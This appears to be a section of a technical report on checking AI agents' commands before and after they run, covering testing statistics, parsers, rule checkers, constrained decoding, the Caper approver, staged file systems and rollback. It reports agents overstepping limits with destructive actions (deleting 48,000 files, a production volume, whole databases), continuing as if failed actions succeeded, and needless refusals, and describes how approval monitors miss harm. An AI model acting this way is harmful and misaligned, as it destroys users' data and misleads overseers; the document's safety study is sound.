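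The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR. Some real requests may also be impossible, which would lower the success rate even if the model made no errors. But these two effects would have to account for a factor of 30 or more, and METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than real work.

### What a run without failures can establish

Suppose an agent passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, n tests without a failure give an upper limit of:

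1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests if none fail, or about 4,700 if one does. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures.

Few agent benchmarks come close to these numbers. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 20 times out of 20 on nearly half of Li, Ko and colleagues' tasks, but 20 successes only show that the failure rate on a given task is below about 14%. Repeating the same tasks is also no substitute for testing more of them. Running 15 tasks 20 times each gives 300 runs, and if all of them succeed, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% when the runs are independent. If the outcome depends entirely on the task, the 300 runs are equivalent to only 15 tests, and the limit rises to 18%.

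The tests also have to detect silent failures. If a validator misses half of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2% after 300 passes. OpenAI excluded sessions from its success rates when its automated classifier was uncertain about the outcome. That is reasonable for tracking progress, but silent failures may be more common in those sessions than in the rest.

Some industries need error rates far too low to establish by testing alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Regulators therefore also rely on analysis of how a system can fail. The US nuclear regulator, for example, models thousands of possible failures in a reactor.

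### Why benchmarks miss rare, expensive errors

If one command in 10,000 destroys a database, a benchmark with 500 commands has about a 5% chance of including such a case. If it does, the error lowers the score by 0.2 percentage points, the same as a misspelt option. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends more repeat runs where mistakes have greater consequences, and reporting the severity of errors as well as their frequency. It also keeps the measures separate, so that a good average can't hide a bad result on one of them.

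Benchmarks also tend to leave out the conditions that cause the worst errors. Li, Ko and colleagues removed tasks with ambiguous goals and tasks whose outcomes a program couldn't verify. Both exclusions make the scoring fair. But agents most often pick the wrong target when a request is ambiguous, and silent failures are most likely to last when outcomes are hard to verify.

Whether a command works correctly depends as much on the environment it runs in as on the request. The script that reportedly deleted 48,000 files in September 2026 would have passed every test on a folder without junctions, so 3,000 such tests would not have revealed the fault. The limit of 3/n on the failure rate applies only to work drawn from the same mix of cases as the tests. If 5% of real jobs involve something the tests never included, and the agent fails on a fifth of those, then 1% of all jobs will fail for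 this reason alone.

A good test set therefore starts with the user's own work, including its vague requests, outdated files and unusual settings. General benchmark scores are a weak substitute. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the author's employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its capabilities index. Results can also vary widely between tasks in one workplace. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of multi-hour research tasks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved running models.

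### Do capable models still need outside checks?

An outside check is anything other than the model's own judgement that can stop or reveal a bad command, such as a permission limit, a test or a person. The argument that even very capable models need them has four premises:

1. Their error rate is above zero.
2. Some of their errors are silent.
3. They write a large number of commands.
4. Some of the resulting losses are impossible to undo.

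If all four hold, an unnoticed and permanent loss becomes likely over enough commands unless something outside the model prevents it.

Progress in AI challenges the first premise more directly than the others. Current models succeed on 95% to 99% of QuoteBench's direct commands and have almost stopped making some simple errors. In *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models*, Scotti, Keim and colleagues (2025) reply that better prompts and further training make errors less likely but guarantee nothing. This is true but proves little, because people offer no guarantees either, and a small enough error rate might be acceptable. Error rates on realistic work are a better reply, because they are still far from negligible. In Li, Ko and colleagues' test, the best model failed a third of the time, and GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 58.3%, below the older GPT-5.4 at 65.4%.

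A model that made fewer errors than the people it replaced would be an improvement even if it still made some. On BIRD, the database query test, people get about 7% of the questions wrong, fewer than the best system does. But auditors found so many faults in BIRD's human-written examples that the true human error rate on this work is uncertain and may not be low.

This weakens the case for expecting perfection from models, but not the case for checking their work. Companies already use reviews, restricted permissions and backups because people make mistakes. A model with the same error rate needs at least as many safeguards. It may need more, because it works faster and a company may run hundreds of copies that share the same weaknesses.

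The evidence on the second premise is mixed. Li, Ko and colleagues classified failures by their main symptom, and a wrong update to the records accounted for 27.8% of failures by o3-pro, an older model, but 2.0% of those by Claude Opus 5. Newer models may therefore make fewer silent errors of this kind. But 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's failures were in a category that includes failing to recover from a tool error, and in some of the failures in that category, the agent continued as if the action had worked.

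The volume of commands is growing quickly. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June they had run for less time than the humans worked. Growth like this can cancel out a fall in the error rate. But someone who runs only one low-risk command a day, with a 0.3% chance of a silent failure each time, can expect about one such failure a year and may reasonably accept that.

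Even if few actions are irreversible, a model that runs enough commands can still make permanent mistakes. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 actions. If one in 1,000 of those were wrong, the sample would contain eight permanent mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke fewer rules and that most violations were of low or moderate severity, but the rare severe ones could still do great damage. Better backups make more errors reversible, but only if someone notices them while the backup still exists. Railway's 48-hour recovery period would not help a company that discovered a wrong deletion two weeks later.

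The four premises show that some loss is likely, but whether a particular check is worth having also depends on how many errors it catches, how many good commands it blocks and what it costs to run. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it runs unattended.

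Falling error rates mainly change which checks are worthwhile. In the log-deletion example, the invented figures gave an expected loss of 2.9 minutes per command. A check that prevented half of that loss would save about 1.4 minutes per command, enough to justify having a person look briefly at each one. If the model made a hundredth as many errors, the same check would save less than a second per command, and only an automatic check would be worthwhile.

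## Checks that read the command before it runs

The automatic checks that use the least compute read a command's text without running it. They usually take a few milliseconds, so a harness can apply them to every command. The simplest only test whether the text follows the grammar of its language, while others limit which files a command may change.

Two figures describe how well a check works. Its recall is the share of bad commands it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of good commands it wrongly flags.

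### Syntax, names and options

The command `bash -n` parses a script, which means it checks the script's grammar without running it, and reports errors such as an unclosed quotation mark. This adds little for a one-line command, because Bash would reject the line anyway. It is more useful for longer scripts, because Bash runs the early lines before it has read the later ones. If line 1 stops a service and line 3 has an unclosed quotation mark, Bash stops the service and then reports the error. Parsing the whole script first reveals the error while the service is still running.

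A command can be grammatical and still name a program that isn't installed. The utility `which` searches for a program in the places where the shell would look. It doesn't detect shortcuts defined in the current session, so it sometimes reports a usable name as missing.

For software packages, a harness can look up the name in the public registry. This catches every unregistered name, but a registered package may still be malicious or unrelated to the task. Giving the model registry information before it answers is less dependable. Djire and colleagues found that it reduced invented packages in only 18 of 32 combinations of small model and programming language.

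The next step is to check the options and values. A program can compare each option with the tool's help text, and a type checker can reject text where a number belongs. Type checks are especially useful for code. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario et al., 2026) cites a finding that about 94% of compile errors in model-written TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, are type errors.

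A September 2026 study by Althoubi tested three of these checks on 9,930 shell commands for 482 installed tools. The 1,986 valid commands came from a human-curated collection of examples. Althoubi created the other 7,944 by damaging commands in four ways, with equal numbers of each.

| Injected error | Check | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Broken syntax | `bash -n` | 100% |
| Nonexistent program | `which` | 100% |
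| Invalid long option (two dashes and a word) | Help text | 91.6% |
| Invalid short option (one dash and a letter) | Help text | 91.6% |

Overall, the checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands, with a false-positive rate of 10.0%. The syntax and existence checks caught half of the invalid commands and never rejected a valid one, but both results follow largely from the study's design. These checks cover two of the four equal groups of invalid commands, and Althoubi had used `bash -n` and `which` to confirm that the commands in those two groups were invalid.

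All 198 false positives were real options that Althoubi's program had missed in the help text. Many had a single dash followed by several letters, which can be either one long option or several short ones run together. When the program skipped options of this form, the false-positive rate fell to 7.0% and recall stayed at 95.8%.

None of the injected errors had this form, so recall could not have fallen. But the options of `find` do have this form, so the version that abstains would not warn about `-mtme` in the log deletion.

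### The errors that models actually make

Althoubi's recall figures are for injected errors, and the mix of errors that models make may be different. The study included only 42 shell commands written by a model, all of them valid, so it can't show how many real errors the checks would catch.

In QuoteBench, the test of shell quoting described earlier, Li and colleagues found that syntax and usage errors made up between 7% and 34% of failures, depending on the operating system and the model's reply format. Most of the other failed commands either stopped with a different error or silently left the wrong result. Parsing and option checks would probably miss most of these. However, QuoteBench's mix of errors isn't typical of everyday work.

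A linter looks for code that is legal but suspicious, such as a shell variable without quotation marks. Li and colleagues ran ShellCheck, a widely used linter for shell scripts, on commands that worked when run directly. It flagged 101 of the 292 commands that failed once a second shell read them (34.6%) and 14 of the 123 that still worked (11.4%). Of the 300 commands that ShellCheck did not flag, 191 (64%) failed this way.

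ShellCheck missed so many because each command was correct on its own, and ShellCheck had not seen the wrapper.

### Why most warnings can be false

A check that performs well in a test can produce mostly false warnings in use if invalid commands are much rarer there. In Althoubi's test, about 98% of the warnings were right when the check could abstain, but 80% of the commands were invalid.

Suppose instead that 1% of an agent's commands are invalid. Of 10,000 commands, 100 are invalid and the check catches about 96 of them. It also flags 7% of the 9,900 valid commands, or 693. Only 96 of the 789 warnings, about 12%, are right. In general, the share of warnings that are right is:

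r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Here r is the recall, f is the false-positive rate, and b is the share of commands that are invalid. In the next table, r is fixed at 95.8% and f at 7.0%.

| Share of commands that are invalid | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 98% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% |

The same check therefore becomes less informative as models improve. A person who gets seven false warnings for every real one will probably start ignoring them, much as users of Claude Code approved nearly every permission prompt.

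A check with no false positives avoids this problem, because all its warnings are right however rare errors are. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking commands that fail the syntax or existence check, but only warning about suspicious options. The warnings could go to the agent, which can easily look up an option in the manual, so even a 12% rate might be acceptable.

### Generation that permits only valid output

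A harness can also stop a model from writing a malformed command. In constrained generation, a program called a constrainer removes every token after which no continuation could make the complete output valid, and the model chooses from the rest.

Suppose a tool for deleting logs expects input such as `{"days": 30}`, where the value must be a whole number. After `{"days": `, the model gives a 60% probability to a quotation mark, which would start a piece of text, 30% to the number 30 and 10% to the number 3. The constrainer removes the quotation mark and rescales the other two probabilities to 75% and 25%, so 30 is still only three times as likely as 3. Retrying without the constrainer until the tool accepted the input would give the same split if the probabilities stayed the same, but it would take more attempts on average.

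Building a constrainer that is both fast and correct is difficult because it has to check tens of thousands of possible tokens at every step, and a single token can contain half a word or two closing brackets. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that some fast constrainers allowed invalid output and others blocked valid tokens.

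Bhat and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove that a corrected version of the GreatGramma algorithm allows exactly the right tokens. The published version could let a model stop partway through a word or symbol. Their proof assumes that a whitespace character can go between any two elements without changing the meaning. This may not hold for Python or for YAML, the usual format for Kubernetes configurations.

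Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of the output. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Each task had a schema that specified the fields and types the output must contain. The models followed the schema in 78.6% to 100% of tasks without constraints and in every task with them.

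The constraints also corrected some values. Two models that had written the prices on a receipt as text gave the right numbers when the constraints required numbers. But when Qwen3-0.6B had to search the web and send an email, it requested only the search. The constraints didn't fix this because the schema accepted a single request. Llama-3.2-1B included the email, but the body of the email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

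Models that already follow the format gain little from a schema. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that adding one changed the accuracy of tool calls by 0.0 percentage points for Llama and Mistral models whose calls were already well-formed. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models extract information from text, GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.3% of the time but got only 79.8% of the values exactly right. "United States" counted as wrong if the reference answer was "American".

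A constraint can cause silent failures if it rejects valid code. Biagiola and colleagues tested a TypeScript constrainer that prevented programs from calling a function before defining it, although TypeScript allows this. In one task, a model had to count palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. Without the constraint, it called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it further down. With the constraint, it could not finish that name after writing `is`, so it wrote `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". The program passed the type check but gave the wrong answer.

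The constraint reduced Qwen-2.5-32B's success rate on the HumanEval programming tasks from 82.3% to 72.3% at the lowest randomness setting, partly because some attempts ran out of time or tokens. Biagiola and colleagues got better results with TOML, a simple configuration format whose whole grammar their constrainer could cover. The constraint improved correctness on TOML by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. All the models in these experiments are well behind the current best, but the results suggest that a constraint should cover the whole language or not be used.

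### Rules about files and operations

Rules can stop some commands that are well-formed but dangerous. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a checker that gives each shell command four scores between 0 and 1 and combines them:

risk = 0.3 × operation + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

The operation score depends on the kind of program the command runs and the options it is given. The path score depends on which files the command uses and whether it reads or writes them. For example, reading the system file `/etc/os-release` scores low, while adding a line to `/etc/profile`, which runs when users log in, scores high. The pattern score comes from 139 rules that describe known dangerous commands, and the structure score reflects features such as hidden or nested commands.

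CARE allows a command with a risk below 0.15 and blocks one at 0.35 or above. For risks in between, it blocks the command if one of the signals is strong enough and otherwise leaves the decision to a language model.

On a test set of 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, CARE caught 75.9% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 0.91% of the safe ones, taking 2.3 milliseconds on average. Without the language model, it caught the same share and wrongly blocked 1.82%. The operation and path scores mattered most in that version. Removing the operation score cut the share of dangerous commands caught to 42.3%, and removing the path score cut it to 52.7%.

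Liu and colleagues also consider a case where 1% of commands are dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, CARE would stop about 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and block about 90 safe ones. About 46% of its blocks would be right, compared with 12% of the warnings in the earlier calculation, because CARE's lower false-positive rate more than makes up for its lower recall.

In practice the share could be much lower. On other sets of safe commands, which included some chosen because they looked dangerous, CARE wrongly blocked 8.1% to 13.0%. Also, most of the dangerous commands in the main test were example attacks, such as opening a connection to an attacker's computer. An accidental error usually looks more like ordinary work, so the 75.9% is weak evidence of how many accidents CARE would prevent.

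Path rules also work only if the path appears in the command. If an agent runs `python cleanup.py`, the paths of the files it will delete are in the script or may be computed only when the script runs. In the reported loss of 48,000 files, the agent had written its own script, which followed links out of the test folder. Checking only the command that launched the script would not have revealed where those links led. File permissions avoid this problem because the operating system applies them whenever a program tries to change a file.

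### Commands that state what they expect to find

Whether a program can check a command depends on how the command identifies its target. In Althoubi's experiment with code edits, described in the first section, when the text shifted by one line, edits addressed by line number silently corrupted almost every file. Edits that quoted the exact code to be replaced never silently changed the wrong place. A line number doesn't show what the line should contain, so the program making the edit can't tell that the text has moved.

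Quoting the code is safer, but if the indentation has changed, an exact quotation no longer matches and the edit fails. The next table shows results for files whose lines had moved or whose indentation had changed. Edits that were neither correct nor silently wrong failed cleanly.

| How the edit finds its place | Correct | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
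| Diff (changes shown with the lines around them) | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Closest match to a quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

Accepting the closest match looks like a good compromise for single changes, but when one edit changed several places, 39.3% of the results were silently wrong. Edits that replaced a whole function by name changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time, even in unaltered files, because several functions had the same name.

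Exact quotations are safe only if the program rejects any that match more than one place. When Althoubi made it take the first match instead, 2.0% of the edits were silently wrong. Althoubi's own method accepts an inexact match only if it is at least 90% similar to the quotation and much more similar than the next-best match. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but on single edits to altered files it succeeded only 51% of the time, compared with 98% for a method that takes the closest match.

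The same principle could make other commands safer. The PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume using an identifier that didn't show which environment the volume was in. Suppose Railway's interface had also required the environment's name and refused the deletion if the volume wasn't in that environment. The agent believed it was working in staging, so it would probably have written "staging" and received an error.

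### Applying the checks to the log deletion

The table lists some possible mistakes in the command that deletes logs older than 30 days.

| Mistake | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|
| An unclosed quotation mark | Parser |
| `fnd` instead of `find` | Program lookup |
| `-mtme` instead of `-mtime` | Option check |
| `+thirty` instead of `+30` | Type check |
| `/srv/app` instead of `/srv/app/logs` | Rule that limits deletions to the log directory |
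| `-delete` before the tests | Rule written for this mistake |
| `+3` instead of `+30` | None |

The first four mistakes would do no damage even without a check, because Bash or `find` would reject the command. The next two would delete files the user wanted to keep, and a check can stop them only if somebody foresaw the problem and wrote a rule for it.

The `+3` command is grammatical, uses a real program and real options, has a whole number where one belongs, and deletes only files in the log directory. A rule against `-delete` would block it, but would also block the correct command. The two differ only in the number of days, and none of these checks has access to the user's request, the only place where the 30 days are specified.

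## Trial runs, simulation and undoing

Developers use `make clean` to delete the files that an earlier build produced. It runs the commands listed under `clean` in a file called the Makefile. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which an agent proposes the same line, `make clean && make`. In one project, `clean` deletes the folder `build/`, which the next build recreates. In the other, it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and its recorded history.

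A check that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases, because the command is the same in both. Reading the Makefile too would help, but a Makefile can call a script that calls another script, or a compiled program that is hard to read. The alternative is to run the command somewhere it can't do lasting harm and look at what changed.

### Five methods and what they assume

| Method | How it works | What it assumes |
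|---|---|---|
| Dry run | A program reports what a command would do without doing it | The real run will do the same |
| Sandbox | The command runs in an isolated environment | The environment resembles the real one, and no effects leave it |
| Snapshot | Software records the state of a system at one moment | The record covers everything the command can change |
| Staged change | Changes go into a separate layer, and the real files stay as they are until someone commits the changes | Someone examines the changes first |
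| Rollback | Software restores an earlier state | Someone notices the error in time, and nobody has done work since that the restoration would erase |

In the formula for expected loss, a trial run lowers the chance that an error goes unnoticed (u), and rollback lowers the cost of repairing a noticed error (C_r).

For the log deletion, a dry run uses `-print` in place of `-delete`, so `find` lists the matching files instead of removing them. If the model wrote `+3` instead of `+30`, the list includes last week's logs, and anyone who knows about the 30-day limit can see the mistake. But the agent then has to write the real command, and it may change the number.

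A sandbox can also mislead if someone fills it by copying the server's logs with `cp -r`, which by default sets each copy's modification time to the current time. All the copies then look new, so `find` matches none of them and the `+3` command appears to delete nothing.

Some previews can do damage themselves, like the database comparison that emptied a live database in July 2026.

### A destructive line in a long plan

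Terraform's dry run, `terraform plan`, compares the written description of a cloud system with what exists and lists the changes Terraform would make. In the list, `+` means create, `~` means change in place, `-` means destroy, and `-/+` means destroy and replace.

Suppose a user asks an agent to label 39 servers with the name of the team that owns them, and to turn on encryption for the customer database. Amazon's standard databases can't switch to encrypted storage in place, so Terraform has to destroy the old database and create a new one. In simplified form, the plan has 39 entries like the first one here and a single entry like the second:

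```
  ~ aws_instance.web_07
      + tags.team = "sales"
-/+ aws_db_instance.customers
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true  # forces replacement

Plan: 1 to add, 39 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The new database is empty, so the customers' data are lost unless someone kept a backup. The warning is on the screen, but a full plan for 40 resources can run to hundreds of lines, nearly all about labels. The dangerous entry also describes a change the user requested. Someone who has read 20 harmless entries could easily skim past it.

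A program can find that entry reliably, because Terraform can also write the plan in a structured format that gives the action for each resource. A harness could stop at any deletion and show the user only that entry. This would not catch omissions. If the model leaves out the backup setting for a new database, the plan lists the new database the user expects, and nothing marks the setting as missing.

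Other dry runs predict only whether a call would succeed, so a request to delete the wrong database could pass. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, cite such dry runs in Amazon's cloud and Kubernetes. They propose that services also show the state that would result, so that a user can approve it.

### Caper: run the command, then decide

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, published in October 2026, makes the trial run and the real run the same run. The agent works in a container, an isolated Linux environment with its own files, and Caper handles each shell command in five steps:

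1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there with network access turned off and holds back the output. A tracing program records file operations, connection attempts and the processes that the command starts.
3. It reduces the trace to a short report of effects. The report lists changed and deleted files, with the old and new text of small ones, as well as attempted connections, output and any reading of files that hold passwords. In one test the median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw trace.
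4. A separate language model, the approver, reads the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report. It answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason.
5. If the answer is "allow", Caper keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent. If it is "block", Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try another way.

In one task, the user asked the agent to migrate a database with `make migrate`, which also deletes three tables. The report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script. Claude Code's auto mode, which judges commands without seeing their effects, allowed the original command.

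Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. They used 682 development tasks from SABER in which an obvious way of doing the job causes harm, such as deleting data or leaking a password. They built the other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, from 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each of these tasks has a harmless version that differs only in the tool's code.

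The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash in every row of the table. The approver in Caper and auto mode was GPT-5.6-luna.

| System | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE (rules about commands and paths) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| YoloFS (staged changes), before user review | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
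| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues also tested three other systems, none of which had a harmful outcome rate below 16.0% on SABER or 62.7% on YoloFS-Ext. The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because only the approval step differs. Replacing auto mode with Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 62.7% to 6.9% when the harm was hidden in a tool, and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER.

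Observing the effects mainly helped the approver let good commands through. When a model instead predicted the effects from the command and the files it could read, the rate of harmful outcomes was even lower, at 3.9%, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With observed effects, it blocked 1.0% of them.

That 1.0% is one twin out of 102, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 5.3%. It also counts only blocks on the command that completes the task. Caper blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks. Only 102 of the 204 were dangerous, so at least five harmless twins had some command blocked.

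Caper also reduced the share of SABER tasks that agents completed safely, from 57.4% without approval to 48.6%. The share that ended with neither harm nor safe completion, for instance because the agent failed, rose from 13.7% to 25.5%.

### How far this protects against mistakes

SABER covers both mistakes and attacks. Of its 682 tasks, 174 test whether an agent chooses a dangerous method for a reasonable request, 275 contain instructions planted by an attacker, and 233 have warnings in the project that the agent should notice. Wu and colleagues give results by type of harm but not for each of these three scenarios, so the fall from 19.7% to 6.7% doesn't measure protection against mistakes alone.

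The results by type of harm suggest that the benefit may be smaller for accidental deletion. Harmful outcomes fell from 27.2% to 4.3% in tasks about leaking information, but only from 14.9% to 10.6% in tasks about destroying files, where CARE did slightly better at 8.5%. In tasks about destroying data, Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 27.3% to 14.3%, about the same as auto mode's 13.0%. Each of these three groups has only 82 to 104 tasks, so small differences between systems could be due to chance.

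*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the agent-mistake scenario separately, for agents with no approver. On average, the 13 models tested did harm in 68.3% of runs in that scenario. The lowest rate was 60.2%, for Claude Opus 4.6. These percentages leave out runs in which the agent failed or refused needlessly. A typical mistake was to reset a whole database when a small change to its structure would have been enough.

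The 68.3% is probably too high for current agents. Wu and colleagues found that SABER's scoring sometimes counted harmless commands as harmful. For example, it treated a search for the text "scp" as running the file-copying program `scp`. Correcting such errors lowered the rates in their own tests by 1.0 to 3.2 percentage points, but the choice of model mattered far more. With the corrected scoring and no approval, DeepSeek-V3.2 did harm in 52.7% of tasks and GLM-5.3-Flash in 19.7%.

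YoloFS-Ext is good evidence about cases like `make clean`, where a reasonable command has hidden effects. It contains no attacker who adapts to Caper, but it doesn't test an agent's own errors either, because the agent writes exactly the command the user asked for.

Caper should also be able to catch some errors that text checks miss. For the `+3` deletion, the report would list the deleted logs, and the approver could compare their dates with the 30 days requested. But if a command deleted thousands of files, Caper would have to summarise them to keep the report short, and the summary might omit the dates.

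### Staging changes for later review

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) present YoloFS, a Linux file system that stages everything an agent changes. The agent sees its edits as if they were real, but the original files stay the same until the agent has finished and the user has reviewed and committed the changes. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and lists the changed files, so the agent can undo its own mistakes as it works.

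Zhong and colleagues tried this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it saw the list of changes and accepted them. In one of these, a script copied a project's source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent mentioned the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment.

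A user could still have rejected the changes in those three cases, but the test involved no users, so it doesn't show how often they would. A long list of staged changes has the same weakness as a long Terraform plan.

The 35.3% for YoloFS in Wu and colleagues' table also describes the files before any user had reviewed them. The agent undid at least one change in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and three of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. This is evidence that agents often fail to recognise damage they have just done, but it doesn't show that Caper is safer than YoloFS when a careful user reviews the changes.

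Staging requires fewer user decisions than approving each command. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and it succeeded about equally often (99% and 98%). YoloFS also covers more than Git, which developers often use to recover lost work. Git tracks only chosen files inside a project, but 42% of the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed involved harm outside the project.

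### Undoing after the fact

The proposal to let language models act and have people check the results afterwards goes back to GoEx, a 2024 system by Patil and colleagues. They argue that people can judge a result more easily than code, provided they can undo the result.

GoEx has two ways to undo an action. It can keep the earlier version, for example by holding a database transaction open until the user accepts the result. This is dependable, but it can make other users of the database wait. Alternatively, a model can write a reverse command, which uses fewer resources but may be wrong. For example, a command to undo sending a Slack message works only if it deletes the right number of messages. GoEx therefore first tests reverse commands for files and databases in a container. Patil and colleagues describe this design but do not measure how often the reverse commands work.

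Later systems plan in more detail how to undo their actions. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a job and runs these in reverse order if the job fails, an approach that database researchers published in 1987. STRATUS has an undo agent that works back through a list of executed actions.

According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a system can be restored exactly only if a complete record of its earlier state exists, the agent has permission to write that state back, and nobody outside the system has seen or acted on the change.

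Restoring a file exactly as it was can erase changes that others have made since. In small experiments with artificial files, Waghmare and Sufi had a second writer edit a file after the agent did. Restoring the snapshot removed both edits. Merging with the saved copy removed only the agent's change when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. Similarly, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had since added.

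*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that a rollback can also make statements in the agent's context untrue. If the agent created a configuration file and a rollback removed it, the context still contains the message that the file exists, and the next command may depend on that file.

### Rehearsing a drive on Mars

A command that gets a Mars rover stuck in sand can't be undone. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so engineers send the commands for a whole drive in advance and see the result later. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again.

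Human planners normally study images of the terrain and mark waypoints, where the rover starts following new instructions. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave this job to Claude for two drives by the Mars rover Perseverance, on December 8 and 10, 2025. They supplied data and experience from years of driving rovers. Claude checked orbital images and slope measurements for hazards such as boulders and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format designed for Mars rovers.

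The engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says this step checked over 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the instructions were compatible with the rover's flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards on the route.

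Engineers also reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Part of the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, so the engineers divided that part of the route into shorter segments. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

A simulation like this can catch a command that the flight software would reject, a waypoint in the wrong place, or a slope too steep according to the map, but not a hazard missing from its model of the terrain. If the terrain model treats soft sand as firm ground, the simulated rover crosses it safely. Both accounts of the drives describe the simulation, but the one specific correction Anthropic reports came from people looking at better images.

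By the method used earlier for runs without failures, two successful drives in two attempts show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 78%. The drives also tested the whole process, including the engineers' corrections and the rover's own obstacle avoidance, so they don't show how well Claude's unedited commands would have worked. The two drives make up about 1% of the distance Perseverance had driven by October 11, 2026, which was more than 45 kilometres according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026).

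### Effects outside the snapshot

Messages and payments are like the rover's drives in this respect. A company can send a correction after a wrong email, but the recipient has already read the first one. A refund returns the money, but it may arrive too late for someone who needed it to pay rent.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds outgoing messages and calls in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. This suits an email sent at the end, but it is harder to apply when the agent needs a reply before it can continue, as when it books a flight and then a hotel for the same dates.

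Caper turns off the network for a similar reason, which limits what it can observe. If the PocketOS agent had worked under Caper, the report would have shown an attempt to connect to Railway, but only Railway could have shown in advance which volume the request would delete.

It isn't always clear in advance which actions are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use and put 115 of them in the most severe class. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI system, only 75 matched the originals. Some disagreements were about whether an outsider might see a change before someone reversed it.

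Copies also differ from the real systems. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their sandboxes lack features of production systems such as cloud permissions, multiple users and long-running services. In the reported loss of 48,000 files, a trial run in a sandbox that held only the test folder would have looked safe, because the folder's links would have led to nothing.

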